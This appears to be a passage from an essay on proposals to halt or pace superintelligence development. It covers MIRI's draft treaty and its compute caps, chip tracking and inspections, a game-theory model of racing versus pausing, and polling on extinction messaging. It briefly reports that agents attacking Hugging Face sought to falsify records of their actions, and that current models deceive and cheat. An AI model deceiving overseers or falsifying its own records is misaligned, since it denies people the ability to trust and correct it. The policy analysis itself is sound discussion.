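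A reply in Persuasion the following month rejected the premises as well as the policy. Its author, who has worked with computers since nearly the start of the industry, argued that intelligence is a subjective judgement, more like beauty than height, so it makes little sense to say that machines will exceed ours. The reply also argued that programs have helped write other programs for decades and that real processes of improvement eventually level off. The author called it preposterous that AI systems would develop their own goals and decide to exterminate people. The reply argued that AI is more likely to save humanity, by designing vaccines or helping to prevent disasters such as an asteroid strike, and that a ban might block such tools.

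Some of these objections miss the argument. A system doesn't need a single measurable quantity of intelligence to be better than people at hacking, persuasion and biology, and improvement can level off far above human ability. The author also says that users can now read a chatbot's deliberations, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face that same month looked for ways to falsify records of what they had done. The objection about benefits is stronger, though a ban on superintelligence would still allow many of the tools. Miotti wants other AI development to continue, and a specialised system for designing vaccines need not be superintelligent. But nobody knows how far ordinary AI could get with cancer or ageing, so nobody knows how much progress the ban would prevent.

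In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Dario Amodei (2026) proposed slowing down instead. He gave two reasons for changing course: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a large group of misaligned agents could do. He worried that a more capable group might take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. His plan has three steps: placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating among companies in democratic countries, and attempting to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

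Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers would have had nothing useful to do with the time. He writes that studying alignment on the models of that period was like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Today's models can deceive and cheat, so researchers can learn a great deal from them, and he believes one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk.

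Miotti replied a few days later in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, writing that slowing down "would do nothing to mitigate the extinction threat". That is too strong if alignment could still be solved with more time. In the invented example, two more years raise the chance of solving it from 15% to 22%, or higher if research speeds up in the meantime. Slowing down would do nothing only if alignment were unsolvable in principle, so that no amount of research would help. Miotti comes close to assuming this when he defines superintelligence as AI that "no human can control". The argument in his June article needed only the weaker claim that a solution isn't in sight.

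Pacing has the opposite weakness, because its supporters have said little about how much of a slowdown would be enough. Leicht complains that nobody knows what pacing means in practice. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warn that slowing AI could deprive society of new cures and other large benefits. They want the government to prepare now with measures that would do little harm if the danger turned out to be exaggerated. A post on a personal blog, *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026), points out that a pause would be convenient for a company that already earns billions, because it could keep earning them while its competitors stood still.

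Amodei became more specific on 30 November, when he proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would include a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, before a company could use a much more capable model to improve its successors. According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, Anthropic introduced its own experimental 14-day waiting period and delayed the main training run of its next flagship model by at least six weeks.

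Eli Lifland (2026) estimated for the AI Futures Project how much these measures would slow AI development, in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. The longer waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day wait, if applied throughout, would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. The postponed training run would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks the forecasting model somewhat underestimates this. All these estimates are very uncertain. In the invented example, a five-month delay to superintelligence would raise the chance that alignment came first only from 15.4% to 16.7%.

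Lifland supports the waiting period and wants a longer one. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than America's lead over China, so a domestic slowdown can't be enough. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume only if that failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing.

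Amodei still calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that the benefits are great, and he believes that people can build AI safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Part of his own plan is also open to the objection that it is infeasible. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected even a slowdown and that Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook".

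In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the worry about authoritarian states applies only to a pause they don't join. He asks Amodei to say whether he would want an indefinite pause that bound every relevant party, and complains that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks AI can be built safely. If Amodei would accept such a pause, Amodei and Miotti disagree mostly about whether China and others would comply. If Amodei would reject it, as Mowshowitz expects, his case depends on the benefits of AI and on his confidence that alignment can be solved while development continues.

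## How a worldwide halt is enforced in these narratives

Whether governments would comply with a halt depends partly on what it would require of them. MIRI's draft agreement, which Scher and colleagues published in November 2025, sets out those requirements in the most detail. It has fifteen articles, with commentary and with precedents taken mostly from arms control. Scher and colleagues call its numbers best guesses and admit that the political will to sign it does not yet exist.

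### Limits on training

The draft agreement limits how much computation, measured in FLOP, anyone may use to train an AI system. Developers could train freely up to 10²² FLOP. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, they would have to hand over their code and data, use only techniques from an approved list, and get written permission from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Training above 10²⁴ would be illegal, although the agreement's technical body could make exceptions for systems it considered safe, such as medical AI or self-driving cars.

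Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what an AI can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they limit training compute instead. They set the prohibited level slightly below what near-frontier developers were using in 2025, partly to allow for better methods. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and MIRI cites an estimate that about 30 models had passed 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025.

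People could keep using existing models. Developers have published the weights of many of these, so no government could recall those models. The draft therefore sets a lower cap, 10²³ FLOP, on post-training, which includes any further training of a model made before the agreement.

### Finding the chips

Governments can check these limits only if they know where the chips are. Under the draft, anyone with more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them at a declared and monitored site, but would still own them and could use them remotely. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university lab.

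A cluster of that size trains slowly. One H100 performs up to 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second at 16-bit precision. If training uses 40% of that capacity, sixteen of them perform

16 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 ≈ 6.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second.

A small unmonitored cluster would take about 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP, the level that requires approval, and about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the prohibited level. Scher and colleagues assume faster 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilization, which shortens the times to 7.3 days and two years.

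The limit on post-training is easier to break. Sixteen chips would pass 10²³ FLOP in about six months, or in 73 days under the faster assumptions, and whoever did this could start from a powerful published model.

Larger clusters are more dangerous but also easier to find. The table below gives Scher and colleagues' training times and target registration dates for each cluster size.

| H100-equivalent chips | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Registered by |
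|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2 minutes | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Year 2 |

Satellites can spot the largest sites, some of which use as much electricity as a small city. Inspectors might also visit every aluminium smelter, because a smelter's power lines could supply a secret data centre. For smaller clusters, governments would rely on compulsory reporting, sales records, interviews with technicians, and payments to owners who hand over their chips. Scher and colleagues think clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to find. The agreement gives each country 120 days to list every covered cluster, but their timetable allows two years for the smallest clusters, so many countries would probably miss the deadline.

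New chips are easier to track because so few companies make them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all the advanced ones, and only the Dutch company ASML makes a machine that the factories need. Any factory that inspectors couldn't monitor would have to stop producing AI chips.

At the monitored sites, inspectors would check that the chips were running existing models and not training new ones. With present methods, training requires much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so slow cables could prevent training while still allowing finished models to run. Operators would have to switch off any chips whose use the inspectors couldn't verify.

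This works only as long as running a model is harmless. Scher and colleagues wrote that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to do much to advance AI research, but that more capable ones would require more invasive controls on everyday use. If Amodei is right that AI has begun to speed up its own development, a halt starting now might need those controls from the beginning.

### Why the draft restricts research

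The draft limits arithmetic, but the danger comes from what an AI can do, and better methods get more ability out of the same arithmetic. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of three each year. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP by outside estimates, or twenty times the prohibited level. If training becomes *g* times as efficient every year, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP matches GPT-4 after

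ln 20 / ln *g* years.

That is about 2.7 years if *g* is 3, and 1.7 years if *g* is 6.

GPT-4 did not endanger humanity, so reaching its level again would not be a disaster, but methods could keep improving past that point. Suppose a dangerous system would take 10²⁷ FLOP with today's methods, a figure chosen only for illustration. Developers could build one within the legal limit after 6.3 years at the slower rate of improvement or 3.9 years at the faster one. A halt meant to last for decades could therefore fail in its first decade even if everyone obeyed the limit.

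Governments could keep lowering the limit, and in an emergency the head of the technical body could lower it immediately for 30 days, but this would not help for long. With threefold improvement each year, the largest unmonitored cluster would have to shrink from 16 chips to about five after one year, two after two years, and less than one after three. Inspectors would then have to monitor ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues doubt is possible and consider morally undesirable in any case.

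Scher and colleagues want to restrict research into better ways of training general-purpose AI, ways of spreading training across many small sites, and better AI chips. Researchers could still work on specific applications such as drug discovery. Scher and colleagues say they are not excited about restricting research and would normally think it a bad idea.

The restrictions would have to work very well. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would stay below the level of GPT-4 for 20 years only if efficiency improved by no more than about 16% a year, compared with 200% a year in the historical estimate. The limit for staying below the invented danger level over the same period is 41% a year. A single discovery could also use up much of the margin. According to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor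 of 7.2, which is nearly two years of progress at the historical rate.

The limit on computing might itself slow the research. One commenter on a later scenario by the AI Futures Project estimated that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large-scale computing. If that is right, the limit would already prevent much of the progress that the research ban is meant to stop. The remaining danger would be an entirely different approach to AI that a few people could develop on common hardware, which is also the kind of project inspectors are least likely to find.

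Enforcement would begin with the technical staff of the top AI companies. Scher and colleagues estimate that there are about 5,000 of them, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical. Inspectors could interview them, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. But about 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences, and millions or tens of millions have basic technical knowledge of AI. If a new approach came from outside the companies, watching their former staff would not help much.

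### Inspections, force and withdrawal

Any member could ask for an inspection of a suspected site. The Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would have to approve each inspection by consensus, so either country could veto one on its own territory. Once an inspection was ordered, the host country would have to give access within 24 hours. The United States and China would also use their own intelligence services to check on each other, and members would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

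If the council found a violation, it could order closer monitoring, make the country give up hardware or call for sanctions. Scher and colleagues would let any member, as a last resort, sabotage, seize or bomb the hardware of a project trying to build superintelligence. The attacker would have to explain its reasons publicly, limit harm to civilians and stop once the threat was over. It could not annex territory or use the threat as a pretext for overthrowing a government. The other members would promise in advance not to treat such an attack as aggression.

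A country that wanted to leave the agreement would have to give 12 months' notice. During that time, it would surrender or disable its covered chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. After leaving, it could still face attack if it tried to build superintelligence.

These threats are believable against a weak country, but much less so against the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. As precedents, Scher and colleagues cite the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, but Iran could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. An attack on an American or Chinese data centre could start the same kind of war that makes the Threat of Sabotage scenario dangerous. Written rules might help each side recognise that an attack was limited. But a government that thought superintelligence was safe would probably treat the attack as an ordinary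 act of war, regardless of any agreement it had signed.

Scher and colleagues mention stronger measures that they left out of the draft. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's clusters, or chips could stop working unless several countries renewed their licences. These measures would restrain a superpower better than a promise would, but with the switches, each country would have to trust the other not to use them in an unrelated dispute, such as one over Taiwan.

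### How governments might get there

Scher and colleagues don't expect governments to sign all of this at once. They describe six stages as a hypothetical path, not a recommendation.

1. The United States and China promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids. Both begin tracking their chips and studying verification.
2. They set up secure communication channels, confidentially describe their most important AI systems to each other once a year, and give notice of major training runs.
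3. They negotiate limits on training and test ways of checking them, while other countries make commitments of their own.
4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. Researchers use the time to work on alignment, and governments prepare for unemployment, misuse and concentrated power.
6. The world builds superintelligence safely.

The final stage is an aligned superintelligence, the outcome missing from MIRI's scenarios. The draft mostly leaves open how people would know it was safe to begin this stage.

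Nobody has to stop during the first three stages. Small steps are more acceptable politically, but Scher and colleagues warn that delay makes a halt harder to enforce, because chips spread, methods improve and governments may build secret facilities. MIRI hopes that an alarming near miss, public pressure or better understanding among policymakers would make governments act faster than they seem willing to today.

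### Other depictions of a halt

Yudkowsky's 2023 article for TIME covered enforcement in a few lines. Governments would shut down the large computing clusters and cap the computing power anyone could use for training, then lower the cap as algorithms improved. They would track all chips sold and be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. MIRI's draft keeps most of this and adds restrictions on research, which would reduce the need to keep lowering the cap.

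*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses much of the same language as the November draft but divides power differently. All members would belong to an International Superintelligence Agency with a 15-seat council. The five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council would each have a seat, and the agency's members would elect the other ten. A majority could approve an inspection, so neither the United States nor China could block one alone. This is fairer to smaller countries and makes cheating by a superpower harder to hide, but it may make the superpowers less willing to join. Both drafts allow unmonitored clusters of up to 16 chips, twice the number the book calls clearly safe.

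ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* (2024) aims to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. Countries would first introduce bans and licensing at home, then build international institutions to keep the arrangement stable, and only then develop powerful AI that remains under human control.

The AI Futures Project calls its July 2026 scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, a recommendation, not a prediction. In the story, a 2029 deal between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, by which time the AI Futures Project expects alignment to succeed. In the previous section's invented example, a ten-year delay gave alignment only slightly better than an even chance of coming first. *Plan A* depends on alignment research going better than it does in that example, and relies on a slowdown to make this happen.

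Plan A also differs in what it restricts. Governments hold back improvements in algorithms while computing power keeps growing, and they require researchers to share their ideas with the public. One commenter objected that openness would help somebody find an efficient algorithm that runs on modest hardware, and wanted governments to treat AI advances like military secrets. One of the scenario's authors replied that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge AI risks and companies' safety claims, but was open to a stricter version if there were the political will.

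Another commenter pointed out that if American and Chinese officials supervised one another's laboratories, both governments would learn of any very efficient algorithm, and each could then secretly use it to run a superintelligence. The agreement would hold only if both feared misalignment enough to refrain even when neither could check on the other. Publishing the algorithm would be no safer, because then anyone could run it.

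One reader preferred to restrict the supply of chips, which would slow algorithmic progress, and thought this might gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. The scenario also sketches a longer halt called Plan S and presents it as a serious proposal that may be better than Plan A.

### What a government gains by stopping

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to argue that a halt can be in a country's own interest. Critics of a halt often argue instead that each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does, so no agreement can last. The paper has not gone through peer review, and two of its seven authors are at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

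In the model, two states each choose once between racing and pausing. A state that races is faster, but if it wins, it has a 15% chance of losing control of its superintelligence, which is a catastrophe for both. A state that pauses is slower but has no risk of losing control. Winning safely is worth 1, and losing to a rival that keeps control is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. A catastrophe is a loss of *C*.

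Suppose that the two states are evenly matched, the winner takes everything (*W* = 1), and a catastrophe is three times as bad as winning is good (*C* = 3). With the paper's lower setting for technological uncertainty, racing against a rival that pauses raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to about 82%. Its expected payoff is then

0.82 × (0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 3) ≈ 0.33.

The same method gives the other three payoffs.

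| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State pauses | 0.50 | −0.19 |
| State races | 0.33 | −0.03 |

In the situation Roussel and colleagues call Trust, each state does better by pausing if its rival pauses and by racing if its rival races. A mutual pause and a mutual race are therefore both stable, and which one results depends on whether the states trust each other.

The paper's formulas also give the limits of this situation for evenly matched states. Both race if *C* is below about 1.6, which the paper calls Preemption, and each pauses even if the other races if *C* is above about 8.9 (Safe Harmony). When one state is ahead, it may pause while the other gambles on catching up (Subversion). A state very far behind would join the leader's pause only if *C* exceeded about 4.2. Making victory less valuable makes a mutual pause easier to sustain. If *W* falls from 1 to 0.7, evenly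 matched states can sustain one once *C* passes about 0.8.

The model fixes the risk from racing at 15%. At that level a halt seems easy, because someone who thinks superintelligence might kill everyone would presumably put *C* far above 9. But governments may disagree about the risk too. If a government thought the risk was only 1%, and racing still gave it an 82% chance of winning, it would join its rival's pause only if *C* were above about 38. If it thought the risk was 90%, as MIRI's leaders do, it would pause whatever its rival did. The premise about alignment therefore affects whether states would comply with a halt as well as whether they should want one.

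The pause in the model also differs from the halt MIRI wants. When both states in the model pause, one of them still builds a superintelligence, and it is always safe. Roussel and colleagues in effect assume that pausing solves alignment. Under MIRI's agreement, the reward might come decades later or never. In the example above, if the delay cut the reward to less than about two-thirds of its original value, racing would again be the better choice against a rival that had stopped.

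Roussel and colleagues acknowledge several other simplifications: there are only two states, each chooses only once, and the race ends when one wins. They add that self-interest may not be enough if states cannot verify what others are doing. They argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as damaging, and point to expert warnings, opinion polls, the 2023 Bletchley Declaration and the new AI safety institutes. But signing a declaration or setting up an institute is a very small sacrifice for a government compared with giving up its most advanced AI projects. The evidence shows that governments have become more concerned, but not that any has come close to the level of concern at which it would stop.

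### Countries that stay outside

MIRI argues that a halt can work without every country joining. If a coalition included the United States, China and their close allies, outsiders would find it virtually impossible to make the most advanced AI chips. The chips they already had would wear out or become obsolete. Members could use the coalition's computers for approved purposes, while outsiders would face import bans on their AI services and restrictions on materials.

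The main weakness of such an agreement is that outsiders can gain from other countries' restraint. According to MIRI, AI researchers might move to countries outside the coalition, companies in member states might secretly send work there, and less careful foreign companies might undercut those that obey the rules. Small countries might stay out because monitoring is expensive. If a country outside the coalition seemed close to building superintelligence, members who doubted they could stop it might abandon the agreement and join the race.

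MIRI's proposed prohibitions would apply across borders. Member countries could not fund, teach or employ anyone for banned research anywhere, and researchers who moved abroad to continue it would risk arrest. Former AI developers would get paid positions in safer research, to make them more expensive for other countries to hire.

MIRI cites North Korea and Iran as examples of how the world can pressure countries that pursue dangerous technology. But sanctions did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons. The world has so far survived a few such failures, but MIRI thinks it could not survive even one misaligned superintelligence. The better argument for a partial coalition is its control of the chip supply, because even a determined country can do little without chips.

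Secret projects inside the coalition may be harder to deal with. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. The danger from hidden chips depends on how many are in one place. If a dangerous system would take 10²⁷ FLOP to train, as assumed earlier, then on Scher and colleagues' figures for training speed, 100,000 chips would need about four months, 10,000 would need three years, and 1,000 would need 32 years. A site small enough to hide would therefore be too slow to be an immediate threat.

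That protection disappears if methods keep improving. After four years of threefold annual gains, the site with 1,000 chips could train the same system in less than five months. Many small sites might also work together, which is one reason the draft bans research on distributed training. Keeping a halt secure therefore depends more on stopping research than on finding every chip.

Restricting research also makes surveillance harder to avoid, because inspectors have to know what particular people are working on, whereas they can monitor a data centre without learning much about anyone's private life. Scher and colleagues suggest narrow powers, openness about their use, and control by several countries. The less well the restrictions on research worked, the more hardware governments would have to monitor, eventually including the home computers that Scher and colleagues want to leave alone.

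### What the stories leave out

Stories about a halt usually treat each country as one person who has finally understood the danger. In the United States, a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. The government might also have to compensate companies whose chips it took, and those companies would lobby and sue. Roussel and colleagues note that a government with elections every four years may act to stay in power even when this is bad for the country in the long run. A 20-year halt would have to survive five American presidential elections, and any of the winners might want to give the 12 months' notice to withdraw.

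Over the decades, a new generation of officials would have to keep paying for inspections even if nothing had gone wrong, and the halt's success would make the danger look exaggerated. Patients and businesses would ask for prohibited AI systems. The technical body could grant exceptions, but each one would make it harder to say where the limit was.

Ordinary electronics would also complicate enforcement. MIRI says an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware. If home computers doubled in speed every three years, a plausible rate, two to five of them together would exceed the limit of 16 H100s after 15 years. Governments would have to raise the limit, inspect people's homes or stop computer makers from improving some of their products. The draft lets the technical body restrict research on consumer hardware if it threatens verification, so a long halt could eventually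 limit the speed of products such as games consoles.

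## Effects on public opinion

Stories about a misaligned superintelligence could lead people to believe that AI threatens everyone's life, to support a halt to AI development, and to act, for instance by writing to a legislator or joining a march. None of these effects guarantees the next. Polls measure what people think at one moment, so to find out what a message changed, researchers need an experiment that compares people who saw it with similar people who didn't.

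### Whether extinction distracts from present harms

Critics of extinction warnings often say that these warnings draw attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people, mostly Americans, between February and June 2024. Participants read five headlines with short lead texts about AI as an existential threat, about its immediate harms, or about its benefits. A control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in tone.

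The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 points, about 6% of the scale's range, in the third. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which ratings rose by 0.31 points, but this increase was not statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses.

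The experiments showed no consistent sign that reading about existential threats distracts people from immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential threats rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower out of ten, just short of statistical significance after correction. In the third and largest experiment, they rated it 0.11 points higher, which is indistinguishable from no change. Even people who had just read about extinction thought immediate harms were the more likely problem.

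This is good evidence about individuals, but it doesn't cover institutions. Parliamentary committees have limited time for hearings and funders have limited budgets, so time or money spent on extinction risk may well be taken from other issues. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point and cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI make its documented harms less visible.

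Reading five headlines is also a much weaker exposure than reading a book in which alignment fails and everyone dies. Hoes and Gilardi did measure willingness to sign a petition for responsible AI development, but the main text of their article covers only beliefs, so it provides no evidence on whether extinction headlines make people act.

### Messages that ask for a pause

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group concerned with public awareness of extinction risks, tested articles and videos closer to the case for a halt. In April 2023 it surveyed Americans before and after they read or watched one of seven items, with about 50 people per item. Its paper *Unveiling the American Public Opinion on AI* reports that the share answering "Yes" to a pause of at least six months in training systems more advanced than GPT-4 rose from 24% to 39%. Support for a pause imposed by the US government,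 if the laboratories didn't act quickly, rose from 22% to 35%.

One item was Yudkowsky's TIME article calling for a complete shutdown. The Observatory's companion post gives the average changes in people's level of concern and in their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction.

| Item | Rise in estimated chance of extinction (percentage points) | Rise in concern (0 to 10 scale) |
|---|---|---|
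| TIME, Yudkowsky | 11 | 1.3 |
| CNN, interview with Stuart Russell | 9 | 1.5 |
| CNBC, interview with Gary Marcus | 9 | 1.3 |
| The Economist | about 8 | 1.5 |
| Fox News video | about 8 | 0.7 |
| TIME, Barten and Yampolskiy | about 4 | 1.3 |
| Fox News article | about 4 | 0.9 |

The two TIME articles make the most interesting comparison, because readers presumably trusted the magazine equally in both cases. Yudkowsky's article raised readers' estimates of the chance of extinction nearly three times as much as the other did, but it raised concern by the same amount. It tied with the CNN video for the largest rise in people's likelihood of voting in a referendum on a temporary halt, 1.5 points out of ten. The Observatory asked only whether people would vote, not how. Final support for a pause by the laboratories was highest, at 54%, after the CNN and CNBC items, which argued for a six-month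 pause rather than a total shutdown.

With only 50 people per item, many of these differences may be due to chance. The Observatory also had no control group, so part of the rise could come from participants guessing which answers the researchers wanted. It found its participants on Prolific, a website whose users are unusually liberal and educated, according to one reader's comment on a similar earlier study, Alexia Georgiadis's *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication*. The reader said that 74% of Prolific users had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. Hoes and Gilardi also used Prolific but balanced their samples for ideology.

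The news source made a visible difference. More than 80% of participants had some trust in CNN, CNBC, TIME or The Economist, but only 55% and 62% of those who saw the two Fox News items trusted Fox. Support for a pause by the laboratories fell after participants read the Fox article.

### The book's argument in front of an audience

On 11 March 2026, Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions at the end. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 of the roughly 180 attendees gave before and after the event.

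Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies proceeded "largely unimpeded by external intervention". The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. 61% of participants didn't change their estimate, 33% raised it, and 7% lowered it.

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Went up | Went down | Average change (percentage points) |
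|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The newcomers may have changed their estimates the most because they had the most to learn, or because they knew the fewest objections. Kestin and Soares can't distinguish these explanations. They note that people who changed their estimates also tended to become more confident, and take this as a sign that those people really updated their beliefs. But people usually feel surer after hearing a persuasive speaker, whether or not the speaker is right. The fall among experts comes from only two people.

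The audience was also far from typical. People who attend an evening talk with that title already take the subject seriously, and their average estimate beforehand was about three times the 16.2% that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023. Soares gave the talk and co-wrote both the book and the study, which had no comparison group. Hearing the book's argument in person for an hour moved this sympathetic audience by about six points. This modest rise was smaller than the one after Yudkowsky's article, though the article's readers probably started from much lower estimates.

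Kestin and Soares asked whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but did not ask about a halt. Before the talk, 93% already agreed, which left little room for an increase. Afterward, 96% agreed, and the share who agreed strongly had risen from 73% to 85%.

### Which messages make people want to act

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tried to find which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. In October 2025 they tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction, and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages each time.

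Among the themes, jobs came first and children also did very well. Existential risk came last overall and was worst or second-worst for most groups, although 18- to 24-year-olds ranked it fourth.

Because people have to choose between messages, this method ranks the messages but doesn't measure how much each would achieve alone. A message about extinction could come last and still persuade many people. Each theme also had only three messages, so a single one could affect the result for the whole theme. One odd message about an AI therapist lowered the result for mental health, and a better-written message about extinction might have raised the result for that theme. People also often say they would sign or write and then don't. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the risk to politics, and often thought it was up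 to them to retrain.

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations for why messages about extinction performed poorly: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. The researchers acknowledge that these explanations come from other fields and that nobody had tested them directly on AI messages.

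The first explanation fits their own results badly. Messages about weapons of mass destruction also evoke mass death, yet they did moderately well. In focus groups, discussion of the children theme repeatedly turned to teenagers who had killed themselves after talking to chatbots. If reminders of death put people off, both themes should have done badly. The third explanation fits better, since people can picture a bomb or a suicidal teenager far more easily than a superintelligence. Google searches followed the same pattern. Trippenbach and colleagues found hardly any for "AI regulation" until the suicides made the news in August 2025, despite three years of prominent warnings about extinction.

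### What fear, stories and numbness predict

A fear appeal is a message that tries to change attitudes or behaviour by describing a threat. *Appealing to Fear*, a 2015 meta-analysis by Tannenbaum and colleagues, combined 248 samples with more than 27,000 people in total. On average, a fear appeal shifted attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations, enough to move someone in the middle of the unexposed group to about the 61st percentile. Fear appeals worked better when they described a severe threat that the audience was likely to face, when they told people about an action that would work, and when they called for a one-time action rather than a repeated one. The meta-analysis found no conditions under which fear appeals backfired.

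"Everyone dies" is about as severe as a threat can be, and it includes the reader. The weakness is the remedy. A smoker can quit, but a reader who wants a worldwide treaty can only join a campaign and hope that it works. The reason to join depends on both beliefs:

risk removed by a successful campaign = P(disaster without it) × P(the campaign succeeds).

Suppose one reader thinks disaster is 95% likely and gives the campaign a 2% chance of preventing it, while another thinks disaster is 20% likely and gives the campaign a 25% chance. By their own estimates, the campaign lowers the risk by about 2 percentage points for the first reader and 5 for the second, so the less frightened reader has more reason to act. This calculation treats the campaign's chances as fixed, but they would rise if more people were frightened enough to join, which is what advocates of blunt messages are counting on.

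The pledge threshold for the march in Washington is sensible because nobody risks travelling to a march that too few others join. The march also involves a single action on one day, which fear appeals are better at producing than the lasting support that a long halt to AI development would need.

Apart from the plausibility that a detailed plot adds, a story can persuade by absorbing its readers. Absorbed readers tend to argue less with a story, so they may come to believe things they would have questioned in an essay. Nobody halts AI development in the Sable story, so its readers might come to believe in the danger without learning of a remedy that works. The AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, in which governments make a deal and humanity survives, could do more to make readers believe in the remedy. Readers also stop being absorbed when something strikes them as absurd, so Scott Alexander's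 complaints about the Sable story's plot matter for persuasion as well as for accuracy.

Numbing is the tendency of feelings not to grow in proportion to the number of victims. A single named child may move people more than eight billion deaths. If people react to a message of certain extinction with numbing, their estimates of the risk will rise more than their concern. If they react with fatalism, their concern will rise too, but they will do nothing because they think nothing can help.

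The Observatory's results for Yudkowsky's article look a little like numbing, because the article changed readers' estimates much more than the other TIME article did but changed their concern no more. The results don't look like fatalism, since readers said they were more likely to vote in a referendum even though the article had told them that carrying on would probably kill everyone. However, a referendum assumes that a government is already offering a pause, and fatalism would show more clearly if people had to demand one themselves.

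### How the question changes the answer

Poll results on AI and extinction vary widely depending on how pollsters ask the question. The first, second and fourth rows below come from the same year and country.

| Poll | Question, in brief | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Existential Risk Observatory, April 2023 | Name three events that could cause human extinction within 100 years | 12% named AI |
| YouGov, April 2023 | How concerned are you that AI could cause human extinction? | 43% at least somewhat concerned |
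| University of Delaware, March 2020 | Should AI be banned? | Few said yes |
| YouGov for the AI Policy Institute, July 2023 | Should reducing the risk of extinction from AI be a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war? | 70% agreed |
| Harvard Undergraduate Association, 2024 | The same statement | About 40% of students agreed |
| Future of Life Institute, October 2025 | Should developers wait to build superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable? | 64% said they should |

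In the spring of 2023, more than three times as many Americans said they were worried about extinction from AI when a pollster mentioned it as brought it up on their own. The July question was even easier to agree with, since respondents could call any number of things a priority without giving anything up.

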